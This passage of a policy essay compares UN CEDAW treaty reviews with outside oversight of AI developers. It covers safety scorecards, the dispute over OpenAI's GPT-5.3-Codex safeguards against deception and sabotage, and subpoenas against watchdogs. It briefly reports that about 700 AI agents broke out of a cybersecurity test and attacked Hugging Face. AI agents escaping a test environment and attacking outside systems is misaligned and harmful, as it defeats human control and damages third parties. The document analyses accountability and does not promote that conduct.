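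Google's delay was shorter, and the company disputed that it was a delay. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and made it free to use within days. The model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, followed on 16 April. Before then, Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. That August, sixty British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google DeepMind told *Time* that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul.

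OpenAI also released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, before publishing its system card. Subscribers to the company's most expensive plan could use the tool from 2 February 2025. OpenAI published the system card on 25 February, when it extended access to cheaper plans.

Whether Google and OpenAI were late depends on the date from which the deadline is counted, and each company chose that date itself. A staged release can be reasonable, since a small group of early users may find problems that the developer can fix before the wider release. That justification is weaker when anyone with a free account can be an early user. CEDAW's deadlines have also become flexible, but the Committee, not the reporting government, changes them.

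California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. Giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A company could try to claim that exception for an "experimental" release to the general public, and the state would then have to decide whether the company had given millions of users the model mainly for development or evaluation.

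CEDAW's experience suggests that a register of AI safety documents should record at least the original deadline, any later deadline, who changed it and the date of publication. The UN keeps a public list of late State reports, but its totals don't show how many deadlines have moved. For AI, the dates are easy to collect because almost all the evidence is public, and checking whether a company published a document on time requires no access to its models. Counting late companies as well as late documents would also be useful, because one company can owe several documents, just as 123 States owed the 236 late reports.

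The Committee's practice of reviewing states that have not submitted a report would also transfer fairly well. Most of the Seoul signatories that have published no framework, including Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and Minimax, have released models whose weights anyone can download. A reviewer could run safety tests on those models without the company's cooperation, whereas the Committee had no comparable way to examine Dominica. Although the tests would not reveal what the company does internally or what it plans to do about a dangerous result, they would remove some of the advantage of not reporting and might persuade a company to write its own report.

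### How often a developer would need a review

A four-year cycle is far too slow for frontier AI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, followed by versions 4.1 in August, 4.5 in November and 4.6 on 5 February 2026, an average of 86 days apart. At that rate, a developer reviewed every four years would release about seventeen versions of its best model between reviews, and more than thirty on CEDAW's actual cycle of about eight years. Not every version is a large step, but a reviewer has to examine them all to know which ones are.

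The problem is more manageable than this suggests because there are few developers. If all twelve companies with a safety framework released a major model every three months, there would be 48 releases a year, almost exactly the number of reviews CEDAW would need to keep to its four-year cycle. A body with the Committee's normal capacity of 24 reviews a year could review each company every six months. The EU's code requires updated reports on the most capable models at the same interval, which is also within the range Anthropic has set for its own risk reports.

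The same number of reviews could take more work for AI companies than for countries. In its October timetable, the Committee gave each country one day of public dialogue. A day might be enough to question a company about its decisions and documents, but testing a model for dangerous capabilities takes much longer, and the reviewer may have to start again when the next version appears. A practical arrangement would be to review each company every six months, with an additional review whenever it releases a substantially more capable model or weakens its framework. The developer should not be the only one to decide what counts as "substantially more capable", for the reasons that applied to Google's experimental release.

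The harm from a late review can also be harder to undo in AI than under CEDAW. If the Committee reviews a country two years late, a law it objects to may stay in force two years longer, but the government can still repeal it. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back, so even a punctual review of such a model is of limited use unless it comes before the release. A backlog would therefore force an AI reviewer to either delay products or let them through unexamined, a choice the Committee has never faced because governments don't need its permission to act.

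### Who pays the reviewers

The treaty bodies depend on the UN's regular budget, which every member state must fund according to a set formula. In a February 2026 statement, reproduced by Third World Network, the Committee blamed the crisis on governments that had failed to pay in full and on time. The General Assembly had already worsened the crisis by approving cuts of around 15% to the budget of the UN human rights office, which provides the Committee's staff. In February, the office's representative told the Committee's members, who receive no salary, that he could not yet promise them a second session in 2026 and that his staff were exhausted.

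Governments under review can underfund the Committee that reviews them, and collectively they have. There is little sign that any did so to escape a CEDAW review. The shortage affects the whole UN, and the largest debtor, the United States, is not subject to CEDAW review. IWRAW Asia Pacific attributes the crisis to "States' pushback against the UN's human rights agenda". That may explain some of the budget votes, but late payment weakens the Committee whatever a government's reasons. ISHR's *At a crossroads* (2026), a joint submission by non-governmental organisations, describes the same steady weakening across all the treaty bodies. In November, the draft resolution before the General Assembly only repeated promises from two years earlier.

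Governments control the Committee's time as well as its money. The Convention normally limits the Committee's meetings to two weeks a year, but a single session now lasts three weeks. In 1995, the parties agreed to an amendment that would remove the limit. It needs acceptance by 126 States, and only 83 had accepted it by February 2026. The Committee has met for longer only because the General Assembly has allowed it to each year.

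Developers, governments or donors could fund an AI review body. If each developer hires and pays its own reviewer, a strict reviewer risks losing the contract. Illinois will have to deal with this problem when its audit requirement takes effect, but CEDAW, though underfunded, does not have it. Government funding avoids this conflict of interest, but a legislature can cut the budget, and large AI companies have the means to lobby for cuts. Donors can lose interest and stop giving.

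A compulsory levy looks better than any of these. Each developer would pay a share set by law, and a public body would choose the reviewers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already works similarly. It recovers nearly all of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, but Congress decides how much it may spend, and the companies don't choose their inspectors.

The UN's difficulties show how a levy could still go wrong, because member states' dues are also compulsory and set by a formula. Under the UN Charter, a country loses its vote in the General Assembly only when its arrears equal two full years of contributions. The Committee lost its first session long before that penalty could affect most of the countries behind on their payments. A levy on AI developers would need to be due in advance and carry a prompt penalty for non-payment, such as a bar on releasing new models.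 It would also need a reserve large enough to cover at least a year of reviews. The reserve would matter more than it does for most regulators because, if the levy were based on revenue, two or three companies would provide most of the money. Without a reserve, a legal dispute with one of them could halt the reviews of all the others.

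## Reports to the Committee from women's organisations

In an ordinary review, the CEDAW Committee has no investigators to check what a government tells it. Its members also stay out of reviews of their own countries, which protects their impartiality but deprives the Committee of the members who know those countries best. *Dissecting Stakeholder Participation in UN Human Rights Treaty Body Activities* (Takata, 2024) describes how outside organisations help fill both gaps.

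### A practice the treaty does not mention

The Convention lets the Committee invite reports from the UN's specialised agencies, but it does not mention non-governmental organisations (NGOs). When the first human rights treaty bodies began work in the 1970s, their members argued about whether they could use outside information. According to Takata, the sceptics came mainly from the Eastern bloc, and some thought NGOs were biased against communist and developing countries. NGOs could approach individual members privately, but members were usually advised not to cite NGO documents or name the organisations in meetings. Trust in NGOs grew during the 1980s, and the treaty bodies officially accepted their participation after the Cold War.

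NGOs have sent the CEDAW Committee shadow reports since 1988, according to a Committee statement quoted in Sveriges Kvinnoorganisationer's *Uttalande från Cedaw-kommittén*. In 1997, the Committee adopted a decision on NGOs, and the UN Secretariat's *Ways and Means of Expediting the Work of the Committee* described how other treaty bodies dealt with them. The Committee issued a fuller statement in 2010. NGOs therefore take part at the Committee's invitation, not by right under the treaty. This meant the Committee could include them without asking governments to amend the Convention, but a less welcoming Committee could exclude them just as easily.

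Since 1997, IWRAW Asia Pacific has helped the Committee and the UN human rights office organise this participation. It trains and mentors women's organisations and holds a coordination meeting the day before they address the Committee. Most national organisations need this help because their country is reviewed so rarely that few of their staff will have attended a review before.

### When organisations can report

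An organisation can send a report before the Committee adopts its list of issues and another before the public dialogue. The first report matters more under the simplified procedure, because a government that only answers the Committee's questions may say nothing about a concern that nobody raised in time.

For the October 2026 session, the deadline for the second report was 4 September, a month before the session opened. IWRAW Asia Pacific advised organisations to address the Committee's list of issues in these updated reports. IWRAW, an older organisation with a similar name, warned in a 2003 guide that reports arriving at the opening of a session "are not guaranteed attention".

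A single organisation may write up to 3,300 words and a coalition up to 6,600, including footnotes. Even a coalition gets less than a third of the space allowed for a State's periodic report. The limits encourage organisations to work together, and ISHR says that joint reports carry more weight and cover a wider range of rights. But a coalition has to agree on its priorities, and a small group's main concern may get only one sentence in the joint report.

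Organisations can also speak to the Committee at a public meeting, where all the NGOs from one country share ten minutes and government delegates may be present. They then brief the members privately over lunch, usually the day before the dialogue, and answer their questions. There is little time to check anything new they say. UN Geneva (2026) recorded that the Committee heard from Vietnamese organisations on a Monday in February and was due to take up Viet Nam's report the next morning. IWRAW Asia Pacific's *Participation in the CEDAW Reporting Process* (2010) also encourages organisations to lobby members during the session for the recommendations they want.

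Organisations can report again at the follow-up stage, which covers up to four urgent recommendations and is normally due within two years of the review. IWRAW Asia Pacific's *94th CEDAW Pre-Sessional Working Group* invites NGOs to send up to 3,300 words on whether the government has acted.

### What local organisations know

One shadow report for Kenya's review in October 2026 concerns women of the Ogiek, an Indigenous people. The Ogiek Peoples' Development Program, Land is Life and MADRE's *Joint Submission to the Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women* (2026) acknowledges that Kenya has reported important measures on land rights, violence and access to justice. But the three organisations dispute how much these measures have changed for Ogiek women. The Convention requires the Committee to ask this kind of question.

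Much of the organisations' evidence comes from the Ogiek Peoples' Development Program's work in Nakuru and Narok counties, where it kept detailed records of community dialogues and forums on gender-based violence. They also draw on judgments of the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights about Ogiek land, which they say Kenya has not fully carried out. They add that official data do not show Indigenous women separately. Readers could easily miss this gap because national averages look complete.

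A Committee member can check some of this evidence more easily than the rest. The Court's judgments are public, and so is whether a government has adopted a policy, such as Kenya's policy on human rights defenders, which the organisations say is still awaiting adoption. The records of the community dialogues are internal, although the organisations offered to show them to the Committee. Unless a member takes up that offer, the Committee has to trust the people who recorded the dialogues.

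Useful reports can come from research as well as personal experience. The GQUAL Campaign's *Civil society warns of setbacks in gender parity* (2026) reports that at Argentina's review in February 2026, academic teams from two universities joined Amnesty International Argentina and several women's organisations in pressing for women's equal participation in decision-making. Researchers like these can compare a government's account with statutes and published figures even if the policy has never affected them.

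### From a claim to a finding

The Ogiek report lists obstacles to justice for women who suffer violence, including "geographic isolation, lack of accessible services, institutional barriers, stigma". Kenyan organisations had a public meeting on 5 October and a private briefing on 7 October, before the government's dialogue on 8 October. *Kenya authorities must take steps to improve access to justice for women* (Velez, 2026) reports that by 6 November, Kenyan disability groups were welcoming the Committee's findings on access to justice.

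The overlap does not show that the Ogiek report influenced the Committee. The findings that the disability groups welcomed concern women with disabilities, and access to justice is a common subject in the Committee's reviews. The evidence of influence is stronger when a Committee member names her source. At Gambia's review in October 2022, the government had to answer the Committee's questions in public. The country's National Human Rights Commission, a state body with a mandate to protect human rights, addressed the Committee. Takata records that a Committee member, Ms Reddock, then asked whether the government would carry out a study of non-discriminatory personal status laws in other predominantly Muslim countries, "as recommended by the National Human Rights Commission".

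The Committee's findings can also omit the source of an allegation. The CEDAW Committee's *Concluding observations on the eighth periodic report of Ireland* (2025) express concern about "reported cases of forced sterilisation, coercive abortion and non-consensual infertility treatment" among Roma women and women with disabilities. The Committee does not say who reported these cases, how many there were or when they happened. It recommends that Ireland set up a mechanism to prevent, detect and punish such practices. This is a reasonable response to serious but uncertain allegations because the mechanism could establish whether they are true.

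In another finding on Ireland, the Committee cites "reports of chronic underfunding of women's rights organizations" and asks the government to ensure that these organisations have enough money. The organisations most likely to make that complaint would also benefit from the recommendation. The complaint may well be justified, but a reader cannot judge it without knowing who made it and what figures they gave. The Committee also notes that Ireland has increased funding for groups that support victims of violence, but calls the funding insufficient without giving figures for the increase or the shortfall.

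### How much of this material the Committee uses

Takata searched the official summaries of public dialogues for direct evidence of influence, counting how often committee members referred to outside information. The study covered three recent sessions of each of three UN committees. To compare NGOs with national human rights institutions, such as Gambia's commission, it included only States for which both had taken part in the review.

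| Committee | States compared | NGO reports | Mentions of outside information with no named source | Mentions of NGOs | Mentions of national institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination against women (CEDAW) | 12 | 70 | 45 | 2 | 9 |
| Racial discrimination | 6 | 38 | 65 | 4 | 3 |
| Civil and political rights | 8 | 93 | 141 | 4 | 3 |

CEDAW members gave no source for 45 of their 56 references to outside information (80%). They cited national institutions nine times and NGOs only twice, although NGOs had sent 70 reports and national institutions 13. They also mentioned outside information less often than members of the other committees, about five times per State compared with 12 on the racial discrimination committee and more than 18 on the civil and political rights committee.

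These figures almost certainly understate the NGOs' influence, because a member can ask about something learned from a shadow report without mentioning the source. Members who do mention NGOs tend to refer to them as a group. Takata thinks they are right to, because naming one organisation can expose it to retaliation and start an argument about its reliability. In 1991, for example, when a member of another UN committee relied on an Amnesty International report, India's delegation called the report "one-sided and not impartial".

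Other researchers have compared the wording of NGO recommendations and concluding observations. Takata objects that a match may be a coincidence, since committee members have other sources, including documents from the previous review. Comparing wording therefore tends to overstate NGOs' influence. The count of named sources covers only the dialogue, so it cannot show what share of the CEDAW Committee's findings began as an NGO's claim.

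NGOs' own accounts describe considerable influence. ISHR's *Engaging prior to the Treaty Body review* says that a joint report by three NGOs contributed to a paragraph on human rights defenders, with three recommendations, in another UN committee's 2018 findings on South Africa. EU SEE's *CEDAW observations note deterioration of women’s rights* describes the findings on Argentina as a response to issues raised by more than ten coalitions and organisations. When so many groups raise similar problems, it is hard to attribute the findings to any one of them. Their agreement makes a claim more credible only if they gathered their evidence separately, because ten reports that rely on the same survey add little to it.

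*Women's Rights and Gender Equality* (2026) introduces the CEDAW Index, an AI-supported dashboard that brings together State reports, shadow reports and concluding observations. The pilot covers only recommendations on gender-based violence. The index could help researchers find matching claims in these documents much faster, but Takata's objection would still apply to each match.

The volume of submissions is also useful evidence about the countries under review. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter*, a study of the torture treaty, Creamer and Simmons treat participation in shadow reporting as a sign that the reporting process has mobilised people at home. But with more reports, committee members have more to read in the same short session. Takata notes that the treaty bodies now face a "flood of information" and must decide which submissions to prioritise.

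### Which organisations get heard

The number of organisations that speak varies greatly between countries. In February 2026, NGOs briefed the Committee on Argentina, the Czech Republic and El Salvador, three of the four States due for review in the second week of its session. No NGO was present to speak about the fourth, Lesotho, according to fundsforNGOs' *Global NGOs Brief CEDAW on Gender Equality Challenges* (2026). Women in Lesotho may have just as much to complain about as women in Argentina, where more than ten groups and coalitions sent reports. International organisations can fill some gaps, but they choose which countries to cover, and relying on them too heavily can prompt accusations that foreigners are imposing their own priorities.

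Part of the problem is the cost of travelling to Geneva, which rises when plans change. The UN confirmed the June 2025 session about three weeks before it began and almost a week after the deadline for shadow reports. Organisations had to write their reports without knowing whether the session would happen, then arrange travel at short notice. IWRAW Asia Pacific says that significantly fewer came than to earlier sessions, although it gives no figures. It says the short notice particularly affected Indigenous women, women with disabilities, sex workers, trans people and ethnic minorities. National statistics often describe these groups least well, so the Committee lost evidence it could not easily find elsewhere.

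Holding reviews closer to the countries concerned can help women's organisations. After the Committee reviewed Fiji at a session in the Pacific in 2025, a coalition of Fijian NGOs called it an "unprecedented opportunity" to present women's experiences directly, as reported in Scoop's *Fiji CEDAW NGO Coalition Welcomes Concluding Observations* (2025). Long gaps between reviews make reporting harder, since the word limit stays the same however many years a report covers. Ireland's last two reviews were eight years apart, which left a single organisation about 400 words for each year.

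The Committee also has no reliable way to tell an independent organisation from one that a government has set up to praise it. The UN's Economic and Social Council accredits NGOs, but the treaty bodies do not rely on its system because its criteria do not suit their work. Several governments have proposed that someone verify the information NGOs provide. Checking factual claims could be useful, but governments could use compulsory accreditation to exclude their critics. Without such a system, members have to compare reports and ask whether an organisation has ever criticised the government it describes.

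National human rights institutions offer a partial solution because their international association accredits them partly on their independence. Those with its top grade, A status, should also have legal powers to obtain documents and inspect premises, which NGOs lack. The CEDAW Committee lets A-status institutions speak during the dialogue itself. But as state bodies they may soften their criticism, and many are short of money. In its findings on Ireland, the Committee welcomed a 12% rise in the Irish commission's budget but still thought it too small for the commission's growing responsibilities.

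The most serious threat is retaliation, since organisations that criticise their government at the UN may face intimidation when they return home. UN Geneva's *Committee on Elimination of Discrimination Against Women Meets with NGOs* (2010) records that NGOs raised this danger with the Committee at a meeting that January and asked for a formal space that took the risks into account. The private lunchtime briefing gives them some protection because government delegates are not present. Not being named in the Committee's findings also helps, but it prevents the public from judging the source and may not hide a small organisation that is the only one working on a subject.

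To write an equally informative report, someone outside an AI company would need a published safety claim specific enough to contradict, evidence that the developer did not select, and the expertise to interpret it. For an unreleased model, getting such evidence generally requires technical access. They would also need money to do the work between one model release and the next. A reviewing body would have to accept reports by a known date and put the important points to the company. Employees and users who supplied evidence would need protection from retaliation.

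## Outside groups that check AI developers

University researchers and small nonprofits already write reports of this kind about AI companies. They compare developers' promises with what the developers have published, and one watchdog has accused OpenAI of breaking California law. These groups have no counterpart to the CEDAW committee, so no official body has to question a developer about their reports or publish findings afterwards, and the developer can choose whether to reply.

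### Scoring the White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies that signed the commitments. Seven companies signed first, eight joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed, by the end of 2024, that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

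The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), Anthropic second with 80%, and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places. Every company had published something about what its models can do, which is unsurprising because this information also helps sell them.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. The average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored nothing. The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but that cannot be right, because none of the other five companies earned more than two thirds of the points, so the average could not exceed 21%. The next lowest score, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who find and report flaws.

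A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the authors found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so the companies had not agreed to publish proof of the other seven. A company with excellent security might also say little about it publicly to avoid helping thieves.

Some of the high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that make neither received full marks. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the authors note that encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation.

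Two of the paper's authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, then settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. Since about half the final answers were yes, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments. For example, the White House text does not explain what a company must do to "empower" a trust and safety team.

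The study therefore scores companies on what they publish. A company that described its red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, could earn the point whether or not the testers did a good job. The authors mainly criticize the White House for setting up no way to monitor the promises. They suggest that companies report on each commitment six months after making it. Outside groups could then contradict these reports, as they do State reports under CEDAW.

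### Grading the safety frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI examined what the twelve published safety frameworks commit companies to do. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so companies can contest them individually.

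Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. Companies could therefore triple the median score by copying commitments that their competitors have already made, even if a young industry can't be expected to meet the standards of nuclear power.

The largest gap was in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. A framework combining the best practices would score 75% there, while the median score was 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development.

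The criteria come from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who is also one of the graders, so a company could fairly say that SaferAI graded it against SaferAI's own ideas. This objection matters much more for the overall percentages, which depend on the choice and weighting of criteria, than for the finding about vague language, which anyone can check by looking up the phrases.

Stelling and colleagues tested whether companies' published promises are complete and specific enough for someone to check later. They used only the frameworks themselves as evidence and did not test process or model claims. They warn that a company's practice may differ from its documents. Under CEDAW, this would be like reviewing a country's equality law without asking how women live. The review is still necessary because nobody can show that a company broke a vague promise, such as a promise to "consider" something.

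### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, runs the check that most resembles a treaty review. It collects public evidence, sends each company a questionnaire and gives the results to a panel of outside experts. In the latest edition, from July 2026, seven volunteers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The table combines some of the Institute's grades with a list of the companies that answered the questionnaire, from Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Z.ai is the new name of Zhipu AI.

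| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | D | F | D | F | No |
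| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F | No |

The five companies that answered the questionnaire also received the five highest overall grades. Companies with better practices may be more willing to describe them, or the others may have lost marks because the panel had less evidence about them. The panel used public information to grade the companies that did not answer, much as the Committee reviewed Dominica without a report.

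The panel also criticised the best performers. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. No company scored above D+ for existential safety, which concerns the risk that people lose control of highly capable AI.

Axios notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. This doesn't make their grades wrong, but companies would find it harder to dismiss grades from a panel with more varied views. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers of open models, whose customers can build in their own safety controls. This objection is reasonable for safeguards, since a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up much of its control over them, but it does not explain why Mistral left the questionnaire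 unanswered.

A narrower problem is that one panel member, Sneha Revanur, founded the advocacy group Encode, which has been in a public dispute with OpenAI since 2025. CEDAW members do not take part in reviews of their own countries, and the Index could adopt a similar rule for reviewers who have ties to a company or a dispute with it.

The Index covers all three kinds of claim, but mostly from secondhand evidence. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, which the panel can often judge from public documents. The Index relies heavily on test results and descriptions that the companies supply for process and model claims. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

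An overall score depends heavily on what it measures. Anthropic scored 80% on the White House promises, 34% on its framework and C+ on the Index. These results are compatible because the first rewards disclosure, the second measures a document against mature industries and the third reflects the opinion of seven experts. A body that used such reports would need to read the individual marks and the evidence for them.

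### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The gradings cover companies in general, but in February 2026 the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, made an accusation about one model. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, which meant OpenAI was treating it as capable enough to help cause serious harm through cyberattacks.

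*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without special safeguards required by its own framework. The framework required these safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop the model itself from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. In 2025 this promise would have been voluntary, but since 1 January 2026 California has required large developers to follow their own frameworks.

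OpenAI answered that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the company had written that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown this ability in testing and that the company's experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said the system card was meant to clarify it.

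The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. It also argued that the company could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

Outsiders could establish much from public documents. They knew OpenAI had put the model in the high category, they could read the framework, and they could see that the condition about autonomy appeared in a document published with the model. OpenAI argued that it did not need the safeguards, and it did not tell Nolan that it had applied them. If the Midas Project's reading of the framework is correct, a court could probably find a violation without examining the model.

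If OpenAI's reading is correct, the case depends on a claim about the model. The company said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had used other tests as proxies. Outsiders could give the released model long tasks and see how it performed, but they could not attend the Safety Advisory Group's discussions or check how the group weighed the results. Even full access might not settle the case, because a reviewer would first have to know how much autonomy counts as "long-range".

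OpenAI may have been right about the model, but its position on the wording is weaker, because a company that finds its own rule ambiguous can amend the rule before releasing a product. OpenAI instead published its interpretation when it released the first model to benefit from it.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and it has shown no public sign since then of acting on the complaint. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a different matter. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit centres on an attack in July, when about 700 of the company's AI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta is relying on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.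 Neither Xinhua's report nor Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) mentions GPT-5.3-Codex or the Midas Project.

Bonta's office may be investigating the complaint confidentially, or may have read it and found nothing wrong. The Midas Project has no way to find out. Women's organisations have no right to a personal reply from the Committee either, but they know when it will question their government and that it will publish its findings afterwards.

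### What employees can tell outsiders

An OpenAI employee could have told the Midas Project which safeguards were in place. Staff can describe first-hand how a developer makes decisions, so they are the nearest equivalent to the women who tell the Committee about the effects of a government's policy.

Insiders' accounts have already appeared in lawsuits. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed over an older model's alleged effect on a user's mental health, cites a warning by senior safety researchers at OpenAI that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". It also alleges, quoting an employee, that Altman overruled his safety team and cut months of testing to one week. These are a plaintiff's allegations, and lawyers choose quotations that help their client. But if the account is accurate, it contradicts a developer's claim about its own process in a way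 that no published document could.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that SB 53 protects whistleblowers. The statute protects only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a developer has violated the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, the developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company.

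The provision does not cover an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety incidents. It also does not protect a safety researcher who takes evidence to a journalist or to the Midas Project, although other laws may help in some cases. Inside information can therefore reach the Attorney General, who may keep it secret, while the groups that write public reports still work from published documents. A state that set up an AI review body could add it to the list of protected recipients. The body could then raise the matter with the company without naming the employee, much as Committee members raise points from shadow reports without naming the source.

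An outside group checking AI developers would find it harder to keep its sources anonymous than a national women's organisation does. Only a handful of people may know what happened in a meeting about one model, and a precise question from the reviewer could reveal which of them talked. The reviewer could partly avoid this by asking every developer for the same records on a regular schedule, so that no single request points to a source.

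### The subpoenas to Encode and the Midas Project

Outside critics can come under pressure too. In August 2025, while California's legislature was still debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI as Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, which had three full-time employees. The Midas Project and its founder, Tyler Johnston, received subpoenas as well.

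OpenAI issued subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, in its court case with Elon Musk over its change from a nonprofit to a more conventional company. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the brief and Encode's incompletely disclosed funding raised legitimate questions about whether Encode was working with OpenAI's competitors. He also said that subpoenas are a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit.

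Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He said OpenAI asked for all his private communications about SB 53. Johnston said that he would happily have answered a question about Musk's money, but that OpenAI had in practice asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

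Kwon's argument justifies asking about funding, because a group that intervenes in a lawsuit between two rivals can expect to be asked whether one of them is paying it. It is less convincing for the broader requests, because Calvin's messages about a state bill have little obvious connection to Musk's case. If Johnston described the request accurately, it would also have exposed former employees who had spoken to him in confidence. Kwon published an excerpt that he said showed every document request in the subpoena to Encode.

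Some people at OpenAI were also uneasy. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. Encode told OpenAI it would not hand over any documents, and by October Calvin had heard nothing more.

The comparison with reprisals against women's organisations is limited, because some governments can imprison a critic, while a company that issues a subpoena needs a court to enforce it, and the recipient can object. But a group of three people can't easily find the time and legal advice to respond, and Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Both groups still criticised the release of GPT-5.3-Codex a few months later. The episode's effect on groups that have not yet written a report, or on employees thinking of talking to such a group, is much harder to observe.

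A review body could reduce the risk by accepting confidential submissions and keeping the names of contributors' sources out of its files. It could also require groups to disclose their main funders, which would answer Kwon's legitimate question at the outset and leave less excuse for wider demands.

### What these reports have changed

The gradings have made companies' practices easier to compare and have led some companies to answer questions. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that companies showed little or no interest in its questionnaire at first, but that more than half of them completed the latest one. He also said the Index was affecting companies' internal discussions, but he runs it and gave no example.

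The grades show little improvement. Of the eight companies in both of the last two editions, only Meta's grade rose, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. The comparison is rough because the institute changes the Index over time. Stelling and colleagues counted 33 indicators in an earlier edition, and the latest has 37.

A serious incident seems to have influenced OpenAI more than any report. According to Fortune (2026), the company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law. One expert told the magazine that stricter rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors, so the change may not have been entirely about safety.

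In response to the Midas Project's complaint, OpenAI publicly defended its reading and admitted that the wording was ambiguous, which is more than many critics get from a large company. The exchange ended with each side repeating its interpretation and nobody in a position to decide between them.

A body required to take up such complaints could have asked OpenAI where the framework made the safeguards conditional on autonomy, when the Safety Advisory Group adopted that reading, and which proxy test results would have led to the opposite conclusion. The company could answer the first question from a public document, but the second would require dated internal records. The answer to the third would give reviewers a standard to apply to the next model, even if they could not verify this model's test results. The body could then publish its own reading of the framework and ask OpenAI to amend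 the text before another release.

The reviewer would need limits on which outside reports it must consider, because campaigners could otherwise flood it with general objections to AI. It could require each report to identify the commitment, cite the evidence and state what remains unknown. The Midas Project's complaint would probably have met these requirements. So would many of the zero scores in the study of companies' White House promises, and the reviewer could ask those companies for the missing evidence.

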